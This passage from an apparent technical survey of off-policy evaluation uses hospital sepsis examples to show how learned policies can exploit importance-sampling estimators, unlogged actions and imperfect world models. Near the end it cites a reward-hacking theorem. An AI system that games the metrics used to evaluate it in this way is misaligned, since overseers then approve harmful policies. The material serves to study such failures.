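A strategic policy can make the shortfall less conspicuous by giving the dangerous dose less often. If it gives that dose 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, its true value is −4.05, but in a log without the dangerous dose, the IS estimate and the average weight are both 0.95. An average weight of 0.95 is unremarkable, since on a log of 500 patients the average weight for the AI system from the five-record example would be at least that far from 1 about one time in five.

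Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a case with nearly the same structure, in which the weight is 1/2 almost everywhere and very large at one rare point. It is a counterexample to a diagnostic they propose, based on the largest weight's share of the total. They also prove that a low sample variance cannot establish that an estimate is accurate. For any tolerance, there is a number of logged samples at which the sample variance will probably fall within it, however different the two policies are. That number can be astronomically large, so the theorem is more a proof of principle than a practical warning.

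Their simulation, which is closer to practice, corresponds to a sequence of 100 choices between two options. The logging policy picks each option half the time, and the target policy picks one option 70 per cent of the time. Every sequence earns a reward of 1, so the true value is 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew from one to a million records, even while the actual error was much larger.

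In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) study simulations of rare events. They find that when the sample is too small and the sampling distribution is a poor match, importance sampling either records no events or approximates the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. The estimate for the dangerous policy fails in a similar way, because it reflects the half of the policy's behaviour that appears in the log.

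### Where zero lies on the reward scale

The hospital could also have coded the outcomes differently. If it rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the dangerous dose earns 0 and the safe dose still earns 1. If it instead subtracts a treatment cost of 2 from every original reward, the safe dose earns −1 and the dangerous dose −102. The table shows all three codings for a log without the dangerous dose:

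| Safe reward | Dangerous reward | Clinicians' true value | Policy's true value | IS for the policy | SNIS for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0.899 | −49.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −1 | −102 | −1.101 | −51.5 | −0.50 | −1 |

With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, importance sampling (IS) estimates the dangerous policy's value almost exactly and ranks it well below the clinicians. With the original rewards, IS still ranks the policy below them but overestimates its value by 50. With the treatment cost included, IS ranks the policy above the clinicians.

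IS adds nothing for behaviour missing from the log, which has the same effect as assigning it a reward of zero. On the scale from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest possible reward, and in this example it is also the true reward of the dangerous dose. On the original scale, zero is only slightly lower than the reward of the safe dose. Once the hospital includes the cost, zero is higher than the reward for any outcome a patient can have.

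Strehl and colleagues set a floor on the logging probabilities, which reduces some of the weights. This cannot inflate the estimate, because they assume rewards between 0 and 1, which makes zero the lowest possible reward. They add that the method may drastically underestimate the value of a policy that relies on rare actions.

SNIS in effect assigns the missing behaviour the average reward of the observed behaviour. For the dangerous policy, that average is the reward of the safe dose, and the SNIS estimate equals the clinicians' average reward in the log under all three codings. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the SNIS estimate, so moving the zero point of the reward scale cannot correct the ranking.

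Non-negative rewards have their own drawback, because a policy can then raise its IS estimate by increasing the total weight. In the log of five sepsis patients, all three mild patients survived, two with fluids and one with vasopressors, so their outcomes give no reason to prefer either treatment. Yet for a policy that always gives severe patients vasopressors, the IS estimate is 0.9 if it always gives mild patients fluids and 1.4 if it always gives them vasopressors. This gain is entirely propensity overfitting. SNIS gives 1 for both policies.

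If the hospital coded survival as −1 and death as −2, the two estimates would be −0.9 and −1.4, and IS would favour fluids instead. With negative rewards, a policy lowers its estimate by putting more weight on the logged actions, but it can raise the estimate by avoiding those actions altogether.

London, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, address this problem when training policies built from decision trees. They subtract a constant from all rewards before maximizing the IS estimate, and report that this was critically important in their experiments. They justify it with an earlier result that maximizing SNIS is equivalent to maximizing IS with suitably shifted rewards. The shift removes the incentive to inflate the total weight, but it doesn't supply the missing records of a rare harm or stop a policy with enough freedom from concentrating on a few lucky records.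 With that much freedom, according to Metelli and colleagues, directly maximizing either estimate would assign as much probability as possible to the highest reward in the log.

### Long sequences and short ones

These errors also occur when nobody designs a policy to cause them. In the experiments in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), choosing the candidate with the best IS or SNIS estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the logging policy, especially on small datasets. Choosing by confidence bounds avoided the worst candidates.

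Doroudi and colleagues show that when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the error can consistently favour a particular kind of policy. Their first simulation has a chain of ten states. Moving left earns 1 and returns to the start, while moving right earns nothing until the last state, where each further move right earns 10. The logging policy chooses at random for 200 steps. One target policy almost always goes left, and the other, which is much better, almost always goes right. With 1,000 logged sequences, IS gave the worse policy the higher estimate about 60 per cent of the time, and SNIS did so about 95 per cent.

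The weights of the two policies have the same probability distribution, so the ESS gives no reason to trust one estimate less than the other. The estimates differ because the rewards fall on different sequences. Random behaviour often produces the small immediate rewards but seldom reaches the large ones at the end of the chain.

A second simulation mixes 2-step and 80-step sequences in equal proportions. One policy does well on the short sequences and the other on the long ones, and the logging policy again chooses at random. When run directly, the policies earned median total rewards of 1.39 and 39.52. Their median IS estimates were 0.98 and 0.010, which reverses the order. A short sequence that matches the target policy at both steps has a weight of about 4, while a long one that matches it at half of its steps has a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The long sequences therefore add almost nothing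 to the estimate, although they contain nearly all of the better policy's reward.

This bias matters for systems whose users can leave, such as educational games or chatbots, because a bad policy may drive people away and so produce the short sequences that IS favours. Doroudi and colleagues suggest computing SNIS separately for each sequence length and combining the results. This method chose the right policy in the second simulation when they weighted each length by its frequency in the log. In another simulation, the policy's choices affected how long a sequence lasted, so the logged frequencies no longer matched those the policy would produce, and the method again tended to choose the worse policy.

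## How can a policy benefit from actions the logs never recorded?

In the earlier example, clinicians gave the dangerous dose once in a thousand cases, so a large enough log would have revealed the harm. If they had never given it, no log of any size would have contained evidence about it. The evaluator's log lacks the dangerous dose in both situations, but collecting more records helps only in the first.

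### Never given, or missing by chance

A treatment is unsupported for a type of patient if the logging policy gives it with probability zero, μ(a | x) = 0. A treatment with a small positive probability is supported, even if a particular log doesn't contain it.

Unsupported actions are common. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) traces many of them to fixed rules. Clinical guidelines exclude some treatments for some patients, and advertising systems show certain adverts only under set criteria. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also lists cost, ethical concerns and oversights during data collection as causes. A hospital may also want to evaluate a drug that did not exist when its log was recorded. According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), existing methods cannot evaluate new actions, and they have the same problem when the logging policy always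 makes the same choice.

A deterministic treatment rule is less of a problem for evaluation if it changes over time. Suppose the clinicians gave every mild patient fluids in one month and vasopressors in the next, with the same number of patients each month. Strehl and colleagues prove that if the same kinds of patients arrive in both months, the expected importance sampling (IS) estimate is the same as if the clinicians had tossed a coin for each patient.

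### Untried treatments count as zero

The proof that IS is unbiased cancels μ(a | x), which is possible only where μ(a | x) is positive. Write U(x) for the set of unsupported treatments for patients of type x. The log never contains them, so their rewards drop out of the expected estimate:

E[IS] = V(π) − Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a | x) q(x, a)

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove this formula in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. The subtracted term is the reward that the policy would earn from unsupported treatments. Importance sampling (IS) counts that reward as zero.

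To see when a policy gains from this, move a small probability ε from a supported treatment b to an unsupported treatment a, for patients of type x:

Change in the expected estimate = −ε p(x) q(x, b)

Change in the true value = ε p(x) [q(x, a) − q(x, b)]

The estimate rises whenever b has a negative average reward. How well a works makes no difference to it.

Suppose 60 per cent of the hospital's patients have mild illness and 40 per cent have severe illness. Fluids save 90 per cent of mild patients, and vasopressors save 50 per cent of severe patients. An experimental drug would save only 10 per cent of severe patients, and clinicians have never used it. Two policies both give fluids to mild patients but differ in how they treat severe ones. The table shows their estimates on a very large log. Where survival is coded as 0 and death as −1, 1 is added to the estimate to convert it to a survival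 rate.

| Treatment for severe patients | True survival rate | IS, survival 1 and death 0 | IS, survival 0 and death −1 | SNIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Experimental drug | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

IS counts every severe patient who receives the drug as a survivor when deaths are coded as −1, and as a death when survival is coded as 1. The second result is close to correct only because nearly all of these patients die.

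Sachdeva and colleagues call the average probability that a policy gives to unsupported actions its support divergence, D. In the example, D is 0.4 for the policy that uses the drug. They describe a case with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy has a D of 0.6 and its unsupported actions all earn −1, IS omits the −0.6 those actions contribute and estimates −0.1 for both policies. An optimizer that maximizes the IS estimate may then return the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

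Strehl and colleagues avoid such overestimates by using rewards between 0 and 1 and their floor, τ, on the logging probabilities. If the logging probabilities are accurate and the policy always gives patients of the same type the same treatment, the expected estimate is also at least the part of the true value that comes from patients whose recommended treatment has a logging probability of τ or more. In the example, this lower limit is 0.54 and the true value is 0.58. If a treatment's true logging probability is below τ, the expected estimate cannot overstate that treatment's contribution, even if the analyst has estimated the probability badly.

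The drawback is that the evaluator cannot detect when an untried treatment is good. If the experimental drug saved every severe patient, the policy's true survival rate would be 0.94, but its IS estimate would still be 0.54.

### How self-normalization hides the sickest patients

On a large log, the average weight approaches 1 − D instead of 1, so the self-normalized (SNIS) estimate approaches

SNIS → [ V(π) − Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a | x) q(x, a) ] / (1 − D)

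This is the average reward over the supported part of the policy's behaviour. For the policy that uses the drug, it is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.90, the survival rate of the mild patients alone. The severe patients do not affect the estimate because their records all receive zero weight.

Under SNIS, switching a group of patients to an untried treatment raises the estimate whenever their average reward under the current treatment is below the policy's current estimate. Under IS, the switch raises the estimate when that average reward is below zero. A policy that exploits SNIS does best by recommending untried treatments for the patients with the worst prospects, who have the most to lose from a bad treatment.

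### Propensity overfitting on a finite log

A policy chosen with knowledge of the log can exploit actions missing from it, even if the clinicians could have taken any of them. Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting. Their example, restated here with rewards instead of losses, has k types of context and k actions. In each context, one action earns 2 and the others earn 1. The logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If no context occurs twice in the log, a policy that repeats every logged action has a weight of k on each record. With k = 100, its IS estimate is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2.

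Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the best action earn 0 and all others −1, which reverses the incentive. A policy that avoids every logged action now has an IS estimate of 0, the same as the best policy.

*Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) describes SNIS as a possible safeguard against propensity overfitting. SNIS does help against these two policies. The one that repeats every logged action can no longer get an estimate above the best reward, and the one that avoids the whole log has no SNIS estimate. But a policy can still inflate its estimate by avoiding only the records of patients who did badly.

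Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, isolate this effect by splitting the SNIS estimate into three terms. Let p̂(x) be the share of logged patients who are of type x, W(x) the share of the total weight on their records, v(x) their true average reward under the policy, and r̄(x) the weighted average of their logged rewards. Then

SNIS = Σₓ p̂(x) v(x) + Σₓ [W(x) − p̂(x)] v(x) + Σₓ W(x) [r̄(x) − v(x)]

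(The paper reverses the subtraction in the second term, but the terms add up to the estimate only in the order shown here.) The first term is the quantity to be estimated, the policy's value for the patients in the log. The second is the error from counting some types of patient more than others. The third contains the ordinary error from random outcomes and from uneven weights among similar patients. In the hospital example, the first term is 0.58, the second is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.32, and the third is 0, so the estimate is 0.90. A policy affects how patients are treated but not which patients arrive, so the second term should be zero.

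Their first example shows how large the error can become. In half of the contexts, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the other half, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy therefore has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, and the log has fewer records than there are actions, with only one positive reward among them. An optimizer can choose the action that earned this reward and, in each of the other logged contexts, an action that was never logged there. That record then gets all the weight, so the SNIS estimate is 1.

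Liu and colleagues also give 1 as the IS estimate, but IS multiplies the reward by the number of actions and divides by the number of records, so the estimate is higher than 1. With 100 actions and 50 records, it is 2. The policy's true value is about −1.5 if it picks at random among the unrecorded actions, because it earns about 0 in the first half of the contexts and about −3 in the second. It also passes up recorded actions that earned −1, the best possible result in their contexts, for actions that may earn −5.

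### A validation set and the unbiasedness of IS

Liu and colleagues write that splitting the data into training and validation sets is generally insufficient. Yet IS is provably unbiased on fresh data for a fixed policy with full support. Another of their examples, with numbers added here, shows how both can be true.

A patient can have one of two procedures. The safe one gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its value is 0. The risky one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and otherwise leads to a series of further operations that always ends with a reward of −5. Its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 (the paper gives −1.5). Suppose the series has 20 decisions with two options each, so there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Suppose also that the clinicians chose at random throughout. The policy under evaluation chooses the risky procedure and, if more operations follow, takes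 one sequence that is missing from the log.

In a log of 1,000 patients, about 250 had the risky procedure and recovered at once. Each of these patients has a weight of 2, so the IS estimate is about 0.5 and the SNIS estimate is 1. Both are higher than the value of the safe procedure.

Nearly every fresh log gives the same result, an IS estimate of about 0.5. Only about one log in 4,200 contains a patient who followed the policy's sequence, and that patient's weight of about 2.1 million brings the estimate down to roughly −10,500. These rare logs bring the average over all fresh logs to −2, as unbiasedness requires. A validation set therefore protects the hospital only if it is likely to contain the policy's actions.

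That condition often holds when there is a single decision. If clinicians choose each of 25 treatments equally often, a validation set of 1,000 patients includes about 40 who received the treatment the policy recommends for them. An optimizer then gains no advantage from having avoided bad outcomes in the training data.

### Shifting rewards and staying close to the clinicians

Making all rewards non-negative removes the incentive to avoid records under plain IS, but not under SNIS. The doubly robust estimator often reintroduces negative values because it weights the difference between each reward and the model's prediction, which is negative for every patient who did worse than predicted. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, for the best choice to stay the same whichever action the log contains, a shift in the rewards would have to make the best action's reward positive and all others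 negative in each context. Finding such a shift is generally as hard as learning the average reward of every action.

The hospital could instead allow only treatments that clinicians choose with some minimum probability. Liu and colleagues find this the most compelling of the existing ideas, but a treatment can meet this minimum and still never appear in the log for a given type of patient. In intensive-care data, almost every exact patient state occurs only once, so the analyst must estimate the clinicians' probabilities with a model. That model may predict their usual choices well but overestimate how often they choose the alternatives.

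Penalizing the variance of the estimate is not enough either, because a policy that avoids a small group of very sick patients can raise the estimate substantially while barely changing the variance or the effective sample size (ESS).

### Restricting a policy to recorded actions

Liu and colleagues propose a rule based on the records themselves. For a patient in state x, an action is eligible if the log contains a patient within a distance δ of x who received it:

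A(x) = { a : the log contains a record (x′, a) with dist(x, x′) ≤ δ }

After every training step, the algorithm sets the probability of every ineligible action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The weights in the neighbourhood of any logged patient then add up to at least 1 − δL|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how quickly the policy's probabilities may change from one state to the next. When this bound is positive, it prevents a policy from ignoring a whole group of similar patients, at least for a single decision. In practice the bound can guarantee nothing, because with 25 treatments and δ = 0.4 it is positive only if L is below 0.1. As the log grows, every action that the logging policy could take becomes eligible.

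They tested the rule in a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy. Each month for 30 months, the policy gives a full dose or none. It is penalised for the drug's concentration and rewarded at the end for the reduction in tumour diameter. The logging policy follows a nine-month dosing schedule with probability 0.7 and otherwise chooses at random, so it takes the scheduled action with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.15. The policy's inputs are the tumour's diameter, the drug concentration and the month, but not the other factors that affect growth, so the problem does not satisfy the Markov assumption. Each of five runs used 1,000 new training episodes and 1,000 new validation episodes.

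Because this is a simulator, the researchers could measure each policy's true value by running it 1,000 times. They scaled the values so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by direct experimentation scores 100. The overestimate in the table is the SNIS estimate minus the true value, where the estimate uses the validation set and caps weights at 1,000. The ± figures are standard errors over the five runs.

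| Method | True value, non-Markov | Overestimate, non-Markov | True value, Markov | Overestimate, Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIS with eligible actions | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.9 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 5.1 ± 2.0 |
| SNIS with a minimum logging probability | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 ± 13.6 | 69.2 ± 10.2 | 24.9 ± 9.7 |
| SNIS with a variance penalty | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 ± 14.3 | 63.3 ± 13.3 | 30.8 ± 12.6 |
| BCQ | 13.6 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 82.7 ± 15.2 | 14.8 ± 14.9 |
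| PQL | 19.6 ± 5.7 | 74.5 ± 6.2 | 100.0 ± 0.4 | −2.7 ± 1.8 |

In the non-Markov version, the two importance-sampling baselines overestimate their policies by about 16 points, but the standard errors from the five runs are almost as large, so the true average overestimate could be zero. The evidence is stronger in the Markov version, where the overestimates are 25 and 31 points, about two and a half times their standard errors.

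BCQ and PQL show most clearly that a validation set can overestimate a policy's value. Both learn a model of future rewards and assume that the problem is Markov. In the non-Markov version, their policies had true values of 14 and 20, but the validation estimate for both was about 94. Neither method maximizes an importance-sampling estimate in training, but the researchers used the validation set to choose settings, which adds some selection bias.

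The researchers made the Markov version by adding the missing information to the state and giving rewards immediately. In this version, PQL, which is pessimistic about states and actions with few records, reached the maximum score and beat the eligible-action method by about 10 points. Restricting a policy to recorded actions is therefore most useful when the records leave out relevant parts of the patient's condition.

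The minimum-probability rule had little chance of helping in this simulator. A threshold below 0.15 excludes no schedules, and a higher one leaves only the nine-month schedule, which scores 68.

### The sepsis records

The same researchers applied the methods to the intensive-care records of 14,971 sepsis patients. Each patient had up to 20 treatment decisions, each a choice among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and 0 if the patient died. On held-out patients, the SNIS estimate was 92.3 for the eligible-action policy, 90.2 for the minimum-probability rule, 86.9 for the variance penalty and 81.1 for the clinicians.

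Nobody can run these policies on the patients, so the estimates can't be checked against true values, and they come from the kind of estimator whose reliability is in question. The 95 per cent intervals of the two leading methods also overlap, and the ranking depends partly on the analysis. When the researchers estimated the clinicians' probabilities with a neural network and selected the best version of each policy from its training run, the variance-penalty method scored slightly higher than the eligible-action method (85.5 against 85.0).

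Other results are consistent with policies avoiding the sickest patients. In the training data, patients who died received 2.8 per cent of the eligible-action policy's weight, but only 0.1 and 0.3 per cent under the other two importance-sampling methods. These shares are weak evidence on their own, because a good policy would also give less weight to avoidable deaths. But for patients with severe organ failure, the eligible-action policy mostly recommended treatments similar to the clinicians', while the variance-penalty policy recommended different ones.

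The researchers considered only policies with an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 200 on the validation set. When they dropped this requirement, PQL had the highest test estimate, 96.3, with an ESS of 1.27 patients.

### Three remedies for unsupported actions

In the tumour simulator, the logging policy could take either action at any time, so limiting the new policy to recorded actions reduced its performance only slightly. Sachdeva and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the logging policy never takes some actions, and compared three remedies. The table shows how each remedy applies to the policy that gives all severe patients the experimental drug.

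| Remedy | What happens to the drug | Estimated survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | The policy may not use it | None until the policy has another treatment for severe patients |
| Extrapolate with the lowest reward | Every patient who receives it counts as a death | 0.54 |
| Extrapolate with a model that predicts 60 per cent survival | 60 per cent of them count as survivors | 0.78 |
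| Restrict the policies to D of at most 0.1 | The evaluator rejects the policy because D = 0.4 | None |

Restricting the actions makes importance sampling unbiased again, but the system must check the logging policy for every new patient after deployment. If developers have updated the system several times, it must check every earlier version too. The restriction also rules out a good treatment even when similar patients responded well to it.

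Extrapolation lets a policy choose actions the logs never recorded. Assuming the lowest possible reward for these actions prevents the policy from gaining by choosing them, and the result does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Predicting their rewards with a model can be more accurate, but the model's errors on these actions bias the estimate, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each one. The doubly robust estimator has the same weakness, because it cannot correct the model's predictions for actions that have no records.

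To restrict the policies, the evaluator needs to know D. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight has an expected value of 1 − D, so the evaluator can estimate D from the log. If the rarest supported action has a probability of 0.01, their formula requires about 7.4 million records to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average weight is within 0.05 of its expected value.

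The guarantee also applies only to a policy chosen without using the log. For the log of five sepsis patients, suppose a policy gives mild patients vasopressors nine times in ten and fluids otherwise, and gives severe patients the untried drug. Its weights are 0.125, 0.125, 4.5, 0 and 0. They average 0.95, so the estimated share of unsupported recommendations is 5 per cent, but the true share is 40 per cent. The heavy weight on the one mild patient who received vasopressors makes up for the missing weight on the severe patients. Optimising a flexible policy on a larger log could produce similar coincidences.

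Sachdeva and colleagues experimented on a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card transactions, and removed support by setting logging probabilities below 0.01 to zero. Plain IS got worse as the share of unsupported actions grew, and much worse when they shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also performed poorly, probably because it often excluded the best ones. The doubly robust estimator and restricting the policies both did well on the two datasets, but the estimator deteriorated when the researchers withheld input features from its reward model. They recommend restricting the policies. They judged each method by how well its learned policies performed, so the experiments did not include a policy designed to get past the restriction.

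### Later work

A hospital could learn about unsupported actions by deliberately trying some of them, but more recent methods try to recover this information without new experiments. Tamano uses each patient's earlier condition. Suppose clinicians never give vasopressors to patients who are mild today, but do give them to some patients who are severe today. Some patients who were severe yesterday are now mild and others are still severe, so as a group they have a positive probability of receiving vasopressors. The method computes importance weights from yesterday's condition, where there is support, and uses them to correct a reward model that also includes today's condition.

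The correction is exact only if the model's error is the same for all patients with the same treatment and the same condition yesterday, whatever their condition today. In the example, the model would have to misjudge vasopressors by the same amount for patients who have improved and for those who have not. The log can't be used to check this, because none of the improved patients received vasopressors. In Tamano's experiments, the method had substantially less bias than standard methods, especially when support was missing for many individuals.

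A language model's actions are whole texts, and a new model rarely reproduces a logged text exactly. *OTROPE* (2026) therefore compares texts by their distance in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each response from the target model, it divides the distance to the nearest logged response by the distance to the nearest other response from the target model. A ratio near 1 suggests good coverage. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the ratio for GPT-4 was about 1. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, it was between 5.7 and 5.9, and the estimation errors were larger. The paper presents the ratio as supporting evidence only, because no finite sample can prove that the support condition holds.

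## How can a policy benefit from errors in a learned model of outcomes?

The direct method relies on a fitted model of outcomes for every treatment, and the doubly robust estimator relies on one for treatments missing from the log. A policy can raise either estimate by choosing treatments whose outcomes the model overestimates, which is called model exploitation. A model can be exploited this way even if its predictions are very accurate on average.

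### Accuracy on the log and accuracy under the policy

Suppose clinicians at a hospital treat sepsis with two drugs and give both to only one patient in 1,000. The survival rate is 70 per cent with neither drug and 80 per cent with either one alone. The hospital's model adds the two benefits together and predicts 90 per cent survival for patients who receive both. But the combination is toxic, and only 10 per cent of these patients survive. The model's predictions for all other patients are correct.

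Write e(x, a) = q̂(x, a) − q(x, a) for the model's error. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the log is

RMSE = √( Σₓ p(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) e(x, a)² ) = √(0.001 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.025

For a policy that gives everyone both drugs, the error in the direct-method estimate is

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) e(x, a) = 0.8

The first formula weights the model's errors by how often the clinicians chose each treatment, and the second weights them by how often the policy chooses it. The clinicians almost never gave the combination, so the large error barely affects the first number. The policy always gives it, so the same error determines the second number.

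A test on held-out patients would probably miss the problem. Outcomes are either 0 or 1, so even a perfect model has a mean squared error of about 0.16 on patients with a survival rate of 0.8. The mistake about the combination adds 0.00064. With 10,000 test patients, the mean squared error varies by about 0.0024 from one test set to another, almost four times as much.

If the clinicians could have taken every action the policy takes, the importance weights limit how far the two kinds of error can differ. The error in the direct-method estimate is the average of w · e over the log, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

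|error of the estimate| ≤ RMSE × √(average squared weight)

Here the weight is 1,000 for one record in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. The average squared weight is therefore 1,000. Its square root is 31.6, so the limit is 0.025 × 31.6 = 0.8, which is exactly the error that occurs. By the original definition of the effective sample size (ESS), the average squared weight equals the number of records divided by the ESS. A policy with an ESS of 1 per cent of the log can thus have an error ten times the model's RMSE. There is no such limit for a treatment that clinicians never gave, because the RMSE on the log doesn't include the model's error on that treatment.

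An optimizer that maximizes the direct-method estimate exploits the error without having to locate it. It gives everyone both drugs because the estimated survival rate is 0.9 with both and 0.8 with one. This choice lowers the true survival rate by 0.7 compared with giving one drug.

### What the doubly robust correction can repair

To see which of the model's errors the doubly robust correction removes, assume that the logging probabilities are accurate and that the hospital fitted the model on separate data. The expected estimate is then

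E[DR] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q̂(x, a) + Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∉U(x)} π(a | x) [q(x, a) − q̂(x, a)]

where U(x) is again the set of unsupported treatments for patients of type x. The second sum omits these treatments because they have no records. For every other treatment, q̂ cancels and leaves the true reward. Subtracting the true value gives

E[DR] − V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a | x) [q̂(x, a) − q(x, a)]

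The correction therefore removes the model's error only for supported treatments. If the policy uses only unsupported treatments, the doubly robust estimate equals the direct-method estimate.

The table shows the expected estimates for the policy that gives everyone both drugs. Its true value is 0.10.

| Situation | Direct method | IS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians gave both drugs to 1 patient in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
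| The same, but the evaluator caps weights at 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Clinicians never gave both drugs | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Capping the weights is a common way to reduce variance, but in the second row it also removes nine tenths of the correction, because records that should count 1,000 times count only 100 times. Importance sampling (IS) errs in the opposite direction.

The first row gives averages over many logs, but a single log may contain no patient who received both drugs. With 500 patients this happens 61 per cent of the time, and the doubly robust estimate is then 0.90. If the hospital approves any policy with an estimate of at least 0.85, it approves this one about 64 per cent of the time with the doubly robust estimator and about 5 per cent of the time with IS. The rates differ because the IS estimate can reach 0.85 only if someone in the log received both drugs and survived,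 while the doubly robust estimate starts at 0.90 and falls below 0.85 only if someone who received both drugs died.

A larger log makes the correction more reliable. With 10,000 patients, about ten of whom received both drugs, the doubly robust estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27. Importance sampling still does better, at 0.10, because the model's prediction is so far from the usual outcome that subtracting it makes the weighted terms larger. If clinicians had given both drugs to one patient in ten, the doubly robust estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.03 and would clearly expose the policy. The correction therefore works best for treatments with many records, where a model is also least likely to be badly wrong.

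### Errors that build up over a sequence

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the evaluator may fit a dynamics model, or world model, which predicts a patient's next state from the current state and treatment. The evaluator then simulates the policy step by step inside the model and averages the rewards. Each simulated sequence is called a rollout.

Small errors at each step can add up over a rollout. Suppose a treatment carries a 1 per cent risk of death each time a patient receives it, and the model predicts no risk. The model then predicts that every patient survives, but 90 per cent are alive after 10 treatments and 37 per cent after 100.

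Rollouts can also reach states that the log hardly covers. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this with DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains its policy on simulated experience. They compared three agents on 31 tasks in robotics and simple games. An active agent collected its own data during training. A passive agent learned from the active agent's complete data, and a tandem agent received that data in the order the active agent had. Neither the passive nor the tandem agent could act in the environment during training.

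In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median place on its route had appeared in the training data 650 times, compared with about 55 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Across the tasks, the passive and tandem agents, which were both offline, often performed worse, and their world models had much larger errors on the states they visited during testing. All three agents had the same training data, so the difference in accuracy came largely from which states each policy visited.

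Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. If the active agent's model overrates some region, its policy goes there and collects data that corrects the model, whereas an offline policy can keep exploiting the same error in simulation. The world model may not be the only cause, because the offline agents still did worse than the active agent, to varying degrees, when given an equivalent model. Letting an offline agent collect new data equal to 6 per cent of its original dataset raised its performance to the active agent's level. To collect such data, a hospital would have to treat patients under a policy it has not yet approved.

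*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them if a policy can exploit it. It adds that a model can generate plausible video of a robot's actions while getting the contact between objects wrong. A policy trained in such a simulator could learn a grip that works only in simulation.

### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

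*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a wrong dynamics model can ever be safe to optimize against. It defines exploitation by the ranking of policies instead of the size of the error. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π if the true dynamics are T, and J_T′(π) its value under the model T′. The two are exploitable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ such that

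J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, the model rates π′ above π although π is better. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable in this sense. It could still lift a bad policy above a fixed threshold, so the definition covers only some of the hospital's risks.

The paper's main theorem says that exploitation is unavoidable under these assumptions:

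- There are finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones by a constant factor γ below 1.
- The set of policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy that results from changing its action probabilities slightly.
- Neither the true dynamics nor the model gives every policy in the set the same value.
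- The two do not rank all the policies identically.

The proof compares a policy's value before and after a small change. Suppose that slightly raising the probability of a certain treatment improves the policy under the true dynamics but makes it worse under the model. Then the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If there are no reversed pairs, every small change that improves a policy under one set of dynamics must also improve it under the other. The paper proves that the two rankings must then be the same for all policies, which contradicts the last assumption.

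The result also holds for sets that contain only good policies, such as all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, and for policies that choose one action in each state with high probability, for example at least 99 per cent. It also applies to errors in the reward function, and in that case it reproduces a theorem on reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022.

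The last assumption already implies much of the conclusion. If two rankings differ, then either some pair of policies is reversed, or one ranking has a tie where the other has a strict preference. The theorem shows that the differences can't all be ties, so at least one pair is reversed. This is a real mathematical result, but it doesn't establish how large the reversal is. The two policies could differ in value by only a millionth. It also doesn't show that an optimizer would end up at such a pair, or that the policy with the highest predicted value is bad.

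The theorem also doesn't cover a finite list of policies, such as three treatment plans a hospital wants to compare, or the set of all policies that never randomize. For finite lists, the paper describes a task in which every possible dynamics model ranks three particular policies correctly, so exploitation among them is impossible. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee this in general. The theorem also doesn't apply to continuous states or to problems where the record omits part of the patient's condition, although both are normal in intensive care.

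### How large a reversal can be

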